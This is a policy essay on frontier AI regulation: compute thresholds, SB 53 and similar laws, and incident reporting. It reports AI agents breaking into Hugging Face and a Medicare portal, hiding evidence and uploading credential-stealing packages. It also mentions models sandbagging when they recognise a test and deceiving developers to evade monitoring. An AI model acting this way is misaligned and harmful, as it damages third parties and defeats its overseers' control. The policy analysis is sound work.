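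Sceptics disputed the interpretation of the incident more than the facts. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, argues that OpenAI had not restricted the agents properly, that the agents followed a logical path to an outside server, and that journalists accepted the industry's dramatic account of the agents' power. The security company Recorded Future titled its analysis *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*. The Foundation for American Innovation called the incident a "normal accident", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for failures that are almost inevitable in complex, tightly connected systems.

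In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) see a legal danger in the word "rogue". By November, a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general were investigating. If they focus on how the agents behaved and neglect how managers designed and supervised the test, they may end up supplying OpenAI's legal defence.

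A company that carelessly let hundreds of agents loose needs outside supervision at least as much as one whose agents outwitted careful engineers, so the case for some kind of law remains. But the two explanations lead to different remedies. If OpenAI was careless, security standards and liability might be enough, without slowing research. If capable agents will find a way around good precautions, better sandboxes will fail too, and the case for limiting capabilities is stronger. Kapoor and Narayanan place themselves between the cybersecurity specialists and the AI safety researchers, many of whom see the incidents as an alignment crisis. The attempts to hide evidence support the safety researchers, but Carson's own account also suggests that OpenAI may have grown lax in overseeing the test.

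### The September warnings

In early September Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then for about four months at Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, replied that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent, and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. According to Fortune (2026), his colleague Samuel Marks wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

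Some people changed at least their public positions. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had long expected a gradual and manageable transition, now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. Amodei called on the industry to slow down, citing the Hugging Face attack as one reason, and Altman agreed. OpenAI said it was pushing for mandatory national safety requirements. Lawmakers from both parties in Congress also voiced concern. Tuoi Tre News' *More US lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026) quotes Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, telling Washington to "wake up", and reports that Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, asked for a special session on AI.

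The people who control the agenda changed their positions much less. President Trump called the extinction issue a "hoax". House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the fears were overstated, that companies could regulate themselves, and that the country would lose its lead over China under a moratorium. Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican who rejected the word "hoax", still wanted industry to write the first rules. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no bill with enough support to pass.

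The warnings drew several criticisms. Ian Krietzberg, a journalist at Puck News, told Fortune (2026) that Coxon had not revealed anything non-public about either company's practices. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball calls extinction a story that the industry has imposed on the public. Many suspected that the warnings were marketing, since Anthropic was weeks from selling shares. Coxon replied that he had left two months before his equity would have vested, as The Next Web reported in *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. Another article in Fortune (2026) counted the episode as at least the fifth notable safety resignation or mass statement from frontier developers since 2023.

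The reply makes it hard to believe that Coxon was advertising, but Krietzberg's objection still holds. Legislators learned from the warnings what well-placed people believe. Those beliefs are some evidence, because these people work with models that no outsider has seen, but they are weaker evidence than test results or documents that others could check.

Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, makes a case for action that barely depends on whether AI could cause extinction. Newport, a computer scientist, does not believe that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own. He still wants action against agents that have hacking tools, few safeguards, almost no limits on what they may do, and days to run without supervision. He argues that developers could stop building them with almost no loss of revenue. Legislators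 could support a rule that narrow while assuming very little about the future. But it would be harder to enforce than it sounds, because a company may need such an agent to test its defences.

### A break-even example

Suppose that a law costs the country $10 billion a year in compliance, delays and lost products, and that it would reduce a $5 trillion loss by a tenth, which is $500 billion. If *p* is the chance of that loss in any one year, the law pays for itself when

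*p* × $500 billion > $10 billion, that is, when *p* > 2%.

The sum is the same if the law leaves the size of the disaster alone and makes it a tenth less likely. It is very sensitive to the other assumptions:

| Change to the example | Yearly chance at which the law pays |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| The law costs $50 billion a year | 10% |
| The law reduces the loss by a hundredth | 20% |
| The loss is $50 trillion | 0.2% |

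People dispute every one of these inputs. Opponents of a law think it would cost more and achieve less, and nobody has years of data from a similar law to settle the matter. The size of the loss also depends on which disaster is considered. If each disaster caused $1 billion in property damage, the minimum in the FRONTIER Act, the law in the example would save only $100 million per disaster, so it would be justified only if the country faced a hundred of them a year. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, divides risk into a hazard, the value exposed to it, and how vulnerable that value is, and argues that "AI" is far too vague to be a hazard. In these terms, controls on models reduce the hazard and resilience reduces the vulnerability.

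The probability is the most difficult part of this calculation. Hubinger's estimate of a 10 percent chance over a decade is about 1 percent a year, so even someone who shared it would reject this law if the loss were only $5 trillion. But at just $1 million for each of eight billion lives, extinction would be a loss of $8,000 trillion, and the law would be worth its cost if the yearly chance were at least about 1 in 80,000.

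That result should make supporters uneasy too. Nobody can tell a risk of 1 in 80,000 from one of 1 in 8 million, and stakes this large would justify almost any law that slightly reduced the danger. They would be an equally strong reason to reject a law that slightly increased it, perhaps by moving development to less careful companies. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such estimates meaningless because there are no past data to calibrate them. Axios notes that inside an AI lab, "10 percent" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Still, a legislator who refuses to estimate the risk has to vote, and a vote against the law implies that the danger is too small, or the law too weak, to justify the cost.

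Whether to legislate before the evidence is in depends partly on how quickly a mistaken law can be repealed. Suppose legislators expect to learn within a year whether the yearly chance is 5 percent or zero. If the danger is real, passing the law now instead of next year is worth $15 billion, which is $25 billion of avoided loss minus the $10 billion cost. If it is not, and Congress repeals the law after a year, the law wastes $10 billion. Acting now therefore makes sense if legislators are at least 40 percent sure that the danger is real. But bad laws tend to stay in force. If repeal took ten years, the waste would be $100 billion, and legislators would need to be 87 percent sure. An expiry date in the law would lower that threshold.

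Permanent damage would lower the threshold. If it raised the loss to $50 trillion, 29 percent would be enough even with the slow repeal. The calculation also assumes that legislators will know more in a year. They might not unless someone requires companies to disclose what they find, which is a good reason to pass cheap reporting rules before expensive restrictions.

### Lost innovation, incumbents and state power

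Opponents also cite drawbacks that are hard to quantify. One is concentrated state power, since officials who can block a dangerous model can also block an inconvenient one. Narayanan and Kapoor warned in 2025 that drastic measures could make matters worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. The danger of concentrated power exists even without a statute, however. Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and that the government already has "tremendous" power over AI companies. Trahan argued that her bill would put the work in the Commerce Department, "out in the open where the public can see it".

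Another drawback is capture, which happens when regulated companies gain control over their regulator. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) describes information capture, in which companies steer decisions without bribery, through the volume and technical complexity of what they submit. Frontier AI seems especially open to this, because developers know far more about their models than any official does. Established developers could then shape rules that they can afford to follow and new companies cannot, as Vance suspected. Companies that control the evidence can also use its absence to argue for delaying a law, so capture is a danger even without one. Independent testers and public disclosure would help in both cases.

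Opponents can cite figures on lost innovation. ITIF (2022), a technology think tank, publicized a study of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018. The study, *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022), followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. More than a third of the available apps left the store when the law took effect, and the rate of new apps fell by 47.2 percent.

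Janßen and colleagues explain the fall with a simple model in which a developer launches an app if its expected revenue exceeds the cost of building it. The GDPR raised the cost, because developers had to pay for legal advice and data protection officers. It also reduced revenue, because developers needed users' consent before they could process data for targeted advertising. Developers cannot predict which apps will succeed, so the apps that disappeared were not only worthless ones. *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that the number of new apps that became successful fell by more than 40 percent. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed.

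Janßen and colleagues estimate that the GDPR reduces consumer surplus, the value that users get from apps beyond what they pay, by 32 percent in the long run. The estimate comes from an economic model and leaves out any benefit to users from better privacy. Apps did become less intrusive, although part of that change continued an earlier trend. The researchers also had trouble finding unaffected apps to compare, because the GDPR applied to anyone handling Europeans' data, wherever they were.

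Legislators can learn almost nothing about a frontier AI law from these percentages. The GDPR applied to hobbyists whose apps earned next to nothing, so even a modest legal bill made them quit. Developing a leading AI system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues, and a company with that budget will not abandon a model because it has to publish a safety framework. The GDPR's consent rules also reduced app revenue, which a publication requirement does not do.

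The mechanism applies to AI better than the numbers do. A rule that delayed a model's release by six months would cut its developer's revenue and hold up every business that planned to build on it. Success is unpredictable in AI too, and because the market has so few developers, losing one promising newcomer could matter more than losing thousands of apps. The burden would be heaviest for companies barely large enough for the law to cover.

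## Which models and companies a law covers

Legislators can choose which companies an AI law covers based on what people use a system for, how much computation went into training a model, what the model can do, or how much its developer earns or spends. A company can avoid coverage under any of these tests, though in different ways.

### Training compute

To apply a compute threshold, a regulator has to know how many arithmetic operations a developer used to train a model. A common approximation for the main stage of training is

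training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the short pieces of text it is trained on. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. Many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and the formula counts only these active parameters.

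Training a model with 400 billion active parameters on 40 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³) = 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations, just under the 10²⁶ threshold in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act. With 50 trillion tokens, the total is 1.2 × 10²⁶, just over the threshold. The two models would probably be about equally dangerous, but the law would apply only to the second.

| Law or bill | Compute threshold (operations) | Money thresholds | How coverage can change |
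|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²³ for basic duties, 10²⁵ for the strictest | None | The European AI Office can add smaller models to the strictest tier |
| SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | 10²⁶ | Training compute worth $100 million | A state agency could have changed the compute figure after 2027 |
| SB 53 | 10²⁶ | $500 million in yearly revenue, for most duties | The legislature decides, after yearly advice from a state department |
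| FRONTIER Act (July text) | 10²⁶ | Revenue and AI spending, for the heavier duties | The Under Secretary can only raise the thresholds |

A company can tell in advance whether it will cross a compute threshold, but this is harder for outsiders to tell. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed only three models above 10²⁶ operations (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. Mythos, which had alarmed the White House the month before, was not among the three. Developers often keep their training figures secret, so a model's absence from such a list does not show that it is below the threshold. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), when California's Department of Technology recommends changes to SB 53's definitions, it must consider whether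 outsiders can verify coverage.

The number of covered models will also grow. JD Supra cites a projection of about 30 models above 10²⁶ by 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Whether the threshold should rise too depends on why legislators chose it. If they chose 10²⁶ because models of that size can do dangerous things, it should stay there, because having more of these models doesn't make each one safer. If they wanted to single out the few developers whose models have abilities nobody has studied yet, the threshold should rise as frontier models get larger.

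Improvements in training methods are a reason to lower the compute threshold, because they let developers get the same abilities from less computation. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post from the Canary Institute, urges the FRONTIER Act's sponsors to let officials lower the threshold, which the July text forbids. But in October 2026 David Sacks attacked a bill that Anthropic had drafted, which put the threshold at 10²⁵ operations, and predicted that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). SB 1047 paired 10²⁶ operations with a cost of $100 million, which implies about $10 million for 10²⁵. A well-funded startup can afford that, and computation keeps getting cheaper, so a 10²⁵ threshold with no exemption for small companies could well have the effect Sacks predicts.

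Legislators also have to decide who may move the threshold. The Institute for Law & AI describes a common compromise in which Congress writes a general definition and an agency keeps a more technical one up to date. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 bill that would give Congress more control. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. This requirement protects companies from an overeager official, but Congress is slow and training methods change every few months.

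### Why compute is becoming a weaker measure

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and the developer's software adjusts it to favour whatever succeeded. Carnegie Endowment (2025) confirms that SB 53 counts this stage, but the formula above leaves it out. The company in the example is only 4 × 10²⁴ operations below the threshold, so a round of reinforcement learning that used 5 percent as much computation as the main stage would put its model over. Much of the computation in reinforcement learning goes into generating attempts that the developer then throws away, and a company might argue that this is not training. Because reinforcement learning can greatly improve a particular skill, such as programming, two models with the same total computation may also have very different abilities.

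Computation at the time of use does not count. A model usually does better on a hard problem if it can reason for longer, make many attempts or work as a team of agents. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so the model in the example could write a billion tokens, the length of several thousand books, with 8 × 10²⁰ operations, less than a hundred-thousandth of the number used to train it. A criminal with a large budget could therefore get much more out of a model than you would expect from its training total.

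Distillation is a third way around the threshold. A developer trains a small model on the answers of a larger one, which gives it much of the larger model's ability. Training a model with 30 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations, less than 2 percent of the American threshold. An early version of New York's RAISE Act covered distilled models that cost at least $5 million in compute. CSIS thinks the drafters were probably reacting to the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model came out in January 2025. The final law does not mention distillation, probably because the drafters realized that other techniques could also produce small, powerful models. That criticism of the clause is fair, but the final law does not cover distilled models below the threshold.

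### SB 1047

California legislators had the first big fight over a compute threshold in 2024, when they considered State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047. According to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, the bill would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, if that computation cost at least $100 million at average cloud prices. If another company modified a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ further operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, the result would have counted as a new covered model. The state could have updated the operation counts later but not the dollar amounts, so if the price of computation had halved, a developer could have used twice as much before reaching $100 million.

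SB 1047 would have required a developer to write a safety protocol before training, protect the model from theft and be able to shut down every copy under its control. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage. It would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. *Guide to SB 1047*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, adds that companies renting out large computing clusters would have had to check who their biggest customers were. Experts told CSIS that even firm European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome at the time.

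Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of modern AI, supported the bill, as did Elon Musk. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, along with several members of Congress from California, including Nancy Pelosi. Some opponents feared it would harm startups and developers who publish their models' weights, while OpenAI argued that the issue should be left to Congress. The legislature passed the bill at the end of August, and Governor Newsom vetoed it a month later.

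Besides asking for better evidence, Newsom objected that the bill regulated models based on their size and cost. It would have applied strict standards to a large model doing something trivial, and those standards did not depend on whether a system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He also warned that small, specialized models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security".

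The first objection is a reason to narrow the law by exempting large models in harmless uses, and the second is a reason to widen it to small models that SB 1047 did not cover. To satisfy both, officials would have to judge models and uses one by one, which is slow and expensive. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same 10²⁶ threshold. Its duties are much lighter, however, and misclassifying a model does less damage if the duty at issue is to publish a document.

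### Rules for uses

Some of SB 1047's opponents wanted no special rules for models. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded Google Brain, compares AI to an electric motor, which can drive a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He thinks legislators should regulate applications such as the bomb rather than the motor. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that developers would stop sharing their technology if they were held responsible for other people's misuse of it.

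The high-risk categories of the EU AI Act come close to what Ng and LeCun want, although the Act also regulates general-purpose models. The categories include systems for hiring, school admissions, credit scoring, policing and border control. A regulator has to establish what the provider intends the product for and how customers use it. People can use a language model to draft birthday cards without regulatory supervision, but the same model faces strict rules when an employer uses it to rank applicants, which seems proportionate. Officials who already supervise banks or employers also know what harm to look for.

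A provider can stay outside these categories by selling its product as a general assistant without mentioning hiring. The Act also exempts some systems that perform only a narrow procedural task, and the provider initially judges whether its own system qualifies.

Regulating uses is also more realistic for most governments. Schwab and colleagues describe Anton Leicht's argument that countries without a frontier developer can do little to control how American companies build their models, so they should govern how people deploy AI within their own borders.

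Schwab and colleagues argue that a model acquires its capabilities in training and passes them on to every product built on it. Whether a model can generate sexual images of children, for example, depends on its training data and safety training, and a regulator who examines a single application may never discover that the model can. In the twenty jurisdictions they studied, prohibitions concerned what people do with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do. Regulators generally can't enforce rules about use until someone has broken them.

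Some dangers arise before there is any use to regulate. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing, and a thief can steal a model's weights before its developer has any customers. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* also points out that the boundary between building and using a model is blurred, because developers keep changing their models after release and other companies build products on them.

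Ng's comparison to motors works well for discrimination in hiring, where the harm depends on what the employer does, but poorly for a model that can attack other computers while its developer is testing it, since motors can't do that. A legislature that wants to address both kinds of harm needs rules for models as well as for uses.

### Measured capability

The most direct approach is to cover a model if tests show that it can do something dangerous. Trump's June order did this with its classified cyber benchmark. An earlier bill drafted by the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, would have done so more broadly. According to Mowshowitz's *RTFB*, the bill placed a system in its "high-concern" tier if it had even one capability that could pose major security risks, or if its capabilities were at or very near the frontier. The bill also had a lower tier for systems above 10²⁴ operations,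 a threshold Mowshowitz considered too low.

A regulator then needs a test for each danger and a score that counts as dangerous. These tests can prove that a model has an ability, but they are much worse at proving that it lacks one. A model that fails to write a working cyberattack may be incapable of it, or the testers may have given it poor instructions, too little time or the wrong tools. A company could deliberately test badly to avoid the law. A model that recognizes a test might also hold back without its developer's knowledge. And the result comes only after training, when someone could already steal the model or it could escape.

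Compute and capability tests work better together. A regulator can use a compute threshold to decide which models need testing, then use the results to decide which of them need stricter rules. The EU can also add some models that fall below its compute threshold to its strictest tier. In 2025 Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* suggested combining computing power, computing cost, test results, revenue and research spending. The effect of such a combination depends on whether a law covers developers that exceed any one threshold or only those that exceed all of them. If they have to exceed all of them to be covered, as with SB 1047's two tests, each additional test gives companies another way to avoid the law.

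### Rules for companies instead of models

In 2025 Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, proposed that frontier regulation should apply to companies rather than individual models. The law could cover, for example, any company that spends more than a certain amount each year on AI research and development. Ball and Ramakrishnan argued that compute thresholds were becoming less reliable as developers found other ways to improve their models. They also pointed out that much of the danger depends on the organization, including how it guards its weights, how it uses models internally and whether its managers listen to warnings. Measuring a single finished model does not capture all of these factors. A spending test also exempts a university or startup that trains just one large model.

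A regulator would have to measure spending, which accountants do routinely, but companies have some freedom in how they classify it. Ball has since drafted a statute that counts spending recognized under ordinary accounting rules and predominantly attributable to frontier AI research, and excludes general overhead. Companies could dispute what is "predominantly" frontier research. The draft makes it harder to avoid coverage by splitting a business into small pieces, because it treats companies as affiliates if one owns at least 25 percent of the other's voting interests.

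The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee added a $100 million revenue test to SB 53 to avoid overburdening smaller startups. According to the committee's later analysis, legislators raised the figure to $500 million to satisfy opponents. They also excluded models below the compute threshold and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust who was covered. Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law* reports the criticism that such thresholds create a "regulatory cliff", where a little growth brings a large increase in duties. A company with revenue near $500 million might delay a contract or shift revenue elsewhere to stay below the threshold.

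Revenue is a poor measure of risk when a company has investors but no product. The June draft of the Great American AI Act exempted every developer with revenue of $50 million or less, whereas the state laws that Future of Privacy Forum compared it with use revenue only to identify "large" developers. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* calls the draft's exemption the "Ilya loophole", after Ilya Sutskever, whose company Safe Superintelligence was worth $32 billion by the post's account. Under the draft, such a company could have trained a frontier model without any obligations to the government.

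The sponsors fixed most of this in July. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office describes three tiers:

- Any developer that trains, or starts to train, a model above 10²⁶ operations has basic disclosure and reporting duties, whatever its revenue.
- A "large" developer also has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the past 36 months.
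- A "very large" developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. The Canary Institute's post estimates that about five companies qualify.

The U.S. House of Representatives bill counts AI spending regardless of how a company accounts for it, so companies have less to gain from creative bookkeeping than under Ball's draft. But a company that spent $20 billion and sold nothing would still be in the lowest tier, because a large developer must pass both the revenue test and the spending test. Congress could close this remaining loophole by treating any company with very high spending as a large developer, whatever its revenue.

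Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and cosponsor, told Ripon Advance that the bill would let smaller innovators build technology "instead of navigating unnecessary federal red tape". Sparing small companies is the main attraction of company thresholds, but critics also see it as their main weakness, because a small company can distil a powerful model or modify one that somebody else published. Michigan legislators have tried to cover cheap models from rich developers with H.B. 4668. It would apply if a developer spent more than $5 million in compute on one model and more than $100 million on all its models in the previous year. It would still not cover a developer with a small budget and a dangerous model.

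Spending thresholds seem a good way to decide which companies should bear expensive duties, such as continuous outside assessment. They are less suitable for deciding who must report an accident, because reporting costs little and matters just as much when the company is small. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape California's approach for years.

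### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are harder to regulate than closed models, which companies keep on their own servers. If OpenAI finds that criminals are misusing a closed model, it can block their accounts, change the model or withdraw it. The developer of an open-weight model can't do any of this to copies that people have already downloaded. Users can also train a copy further to remove its safeguards, often for a tiny fraction of the cost of the original training.

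Open weights also do a lot of good. Outside researchers can study a model's internal workings and test safety methods without asking a company's permission. A startup can build on a free model instead of paying a rival, and a hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patients' records outside the hospital.

The July FRONTIER Act does not ban publishing model weights, but it lists their release as an example of a change that may require a new assessment of catastrophic risk. The assessment would come before the release, which the developer cannot reverse. The bill leaves the detailed criteria to the Under Secretary. It is less clear about how it treats people who download and modify a model. Its compute count includes both the original training and later changes, so a startup that lightly modified a model above 10²⁶ operations might wonder whether it had become a frontier developer.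 SB 1047 was clearer on this point because it set a separate threshold for modified models.

The effect of restricting open-weight models also depends on how far they lag behind closed models. If the lag is short, a dangerous ability that appears in a closed model will soon appear in a model anyone can download.

An American ban on publishing model weights might do little to lengthen that delay, because Chinese companies such as DeepSeek publish theirs too. American users could keep downloading those models, and American companies could lose customers to Chinese rivals. A ban would make more sense if China adopted a similar rule, or if American developers released models well ahead of those already available.

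## Disclosure, incident reports and whistleblowers

California, New York and Illinois have passed transparency laws for frontier developers. The laws are closely related, but they differ in their deadlines, fines and protections for employees.

### One developer under SB 53

Suppose a company had $2 billion in revenue last year and is about to release a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Because its revenue is above $500 million, California's SB 53 treats it as a "large frontier developer" with the full set of duties. These duties appear in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), in AGORA's archive of AI laws.

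The company must publish a safety framework on its website and review it at least once a year. The framework must cover, among other things, the protection of unreleased weights, the use of outside assessors, and the risks of running the company's models internally. The company may make major changes at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

By the day of release, the company must also publish a transparency report. Every frontier developer must list basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It may black out trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but it must describe and justify what it removed and keep the full text for five years.

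The company sends California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use. It sends these summaries, which the public does not see, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

If the company discovers a "critical safety incident", it has 15 days to tell Cal OES. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event count:

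- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, materializes and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

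The company faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish a required document or report an incident, makes a materially false statement about its risks, or breaks its own framework. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty. For a company of this size, $1 million is less than four and a half hours of revenue, so the publicity of a lawsuit would probably worry it more than the fine. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents too, but SB 53 sets no penalty if they don't.

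### New York, Illinois and the EU

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's AISMA copy most of this. Both give developers 72 hours to report an incident and allow fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Both also require large developers to keep ownership and business information on file with the state. New York's Department of Financial Services can write more detailed rules, and Illinois also requires developers to hire outside auditors.

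The EU relies on a code of practice for general-purpose models. Signing it is voluntary, but a company can follow it to show that it complies with the binding EU AI Act. Signatories send their framework and a report on each of their most advanced models to the European AI Office, and publish summaries only where these would help reduce the risks. European officials therefore get a fuller account than Californian officials, though the public may see less than it does in California.

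| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (AISMA) | EU code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
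| Whistleblower protection | Safety staff who report violations or catastrophic dangers | None in the act | Similar to California's | People who report violations, under a separate EU directive |

For the company in the example, the highest European fine would be $60 million.

IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that the EU's definition of a "serious incident" is much broader than California's and includes environmental damage and violations of fundamental rights. But it fits frontier models poorly. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that the drafters wrote the definition for finished AI systems and never adapted it when they added rules for models. "Serious harm to property" seems to mean physical property, which would leave out most hacking. The European Commission has tried to close the gap with guidelines that add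 "serious cybersecurity breaches", and the code gives signatories five days to report one, but neither document is binding on courts.

### The argument for starting with disclosure

SB 53 follows an approach that its supporters call "trust but verify". As Singer and colleagues describe it, the state trusts developers, who have most of the expertise, to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies then check the companies' claims. The law is supposed to ease the evidence dilemma because officials and customers learn what only the developer knew, and legislators collect evidence for later rules.

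Disclosure also makes a company's promises enforceable, because California can now fine a company that breaks its own framework. This is part of John Bailey's argument in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three state laws for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. Bailey calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. A rule that requires a company to publish whatever tests it uses still works after the tests change.

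This approach is weak because a company can comply while saying very little. xAI's brief framework, for example, satisfies SB 53 because it addresses each topic the law lists. Bullock sees no realistic way for California to demand the detail that xAI's competitors provide. Making promises enforceable may even make the problem worse. A developer can be fined for leaving out a specific safeguard it promised, but a promise to "take appropriate measures" is hard to violate, so a careful lawyer would advise vague wording.

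Legislators could let an agency set minimum contents, as the FRONTIER Act would. New York's financial regulator might try something similar, though Bullock doubts that it could supervise Californian software companies as closely as a federal department could. The EU code is already more specific than SB 53. xAI signed its safety chapter in 2025, but Meta refused to sign any of the code.

Verification is also weak in California. LawAI notes that SB 53 does not authorize Cal OES to order a technical investigation or a follow-up report after an incident. The quarterly summaries cover only the assessments a developer chooses to make, so a company can limit what officials learn by studying its internal risks less thoroughly. Singer and colleagues, who support the law, agree that California needs better ways to evaluate models and more information about serious incidents.

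### Compliance in 2026

Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework, but checking whether the company follows it or reports every incident is much harder, because SB 53 exempts incident reports, internal-use summaries and employees' reports from the state's public records law. Cal OES will produce a yearly summary from January 2027, with combined figures and no company names. The studies that scored companies' disclosures before 2026 covered voluntary promises, so they can't show whether the law has changed anything.

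At least one group has publicly accused a developer of breaking SB 53. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog, said that OpenAI had violated its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI had rated the model's cyber capabilities as high. The Midas Project argued that this rating required safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developer's wishes, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. According to Fortune, OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous. If a court accepts the developer's reading whenever the text is unclear, making frameworks enforceable will constrain developers much less than supporters hope.

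By early December 2026, eleven months after SB 53 took effect, no penalty under it was publicly known. California did sue OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face break-in, which the state called a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. The lack of known penalties is weak evidence that companies are complying, because the Attorney General would have trouble detecting most violations.

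### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The breach is a useful test of the reporting rules because it alarmed the government but caused little measurable harm.

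SB 53 probably did not require a report. Nobody is known to have died or been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The remaining ground for a report is that the model deceived its developer, and an agent can break into somebody else's computers without doing that. The law also covers only incidents that involve a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

Even if the breach had qualified, OpenAI would have had 15 days from discovering it to report it to Cal OES. A developer that monitors its agents badly may discover an incident months later and still report it on time. SB 53 lets Cal OES pass a report to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but does not mention foreign governments. It also does not require developers to notify the organization whose computers the model entered, which is the notice Australia most needed.

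New York's law and Illinois's AISMA would have set a shorter deadline, but neither was in force. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and the governor of Illinois had not yet signed AISMA. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison, their definitions of an incident also generally require actual harm. The June federal draft dropped that condition, so it might have covered the breach and required a report to CAISI within 15 days.

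The EU rules come closest to requiring a report. OpenAI signed the code, and LawAI argues that a "serious cybersecurity breach" includes attacks that a model carries out as well as attacks on the model. If that reading is right and this breach was serious enough, OpenAI had five days to inform the AI Office. But the AI Act applies to models that a company has placed on the EU market, so a developer could argue that the Act doesn't cover an agent running on an unreleased model. OpenAI has not said whether it reported the breach to the AI Office.

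OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office, but it did not report an incident in May in which its agents uploaded hundreds of packages to RubyGems, a public software library. Some of the packages tried to steal users' credentials.

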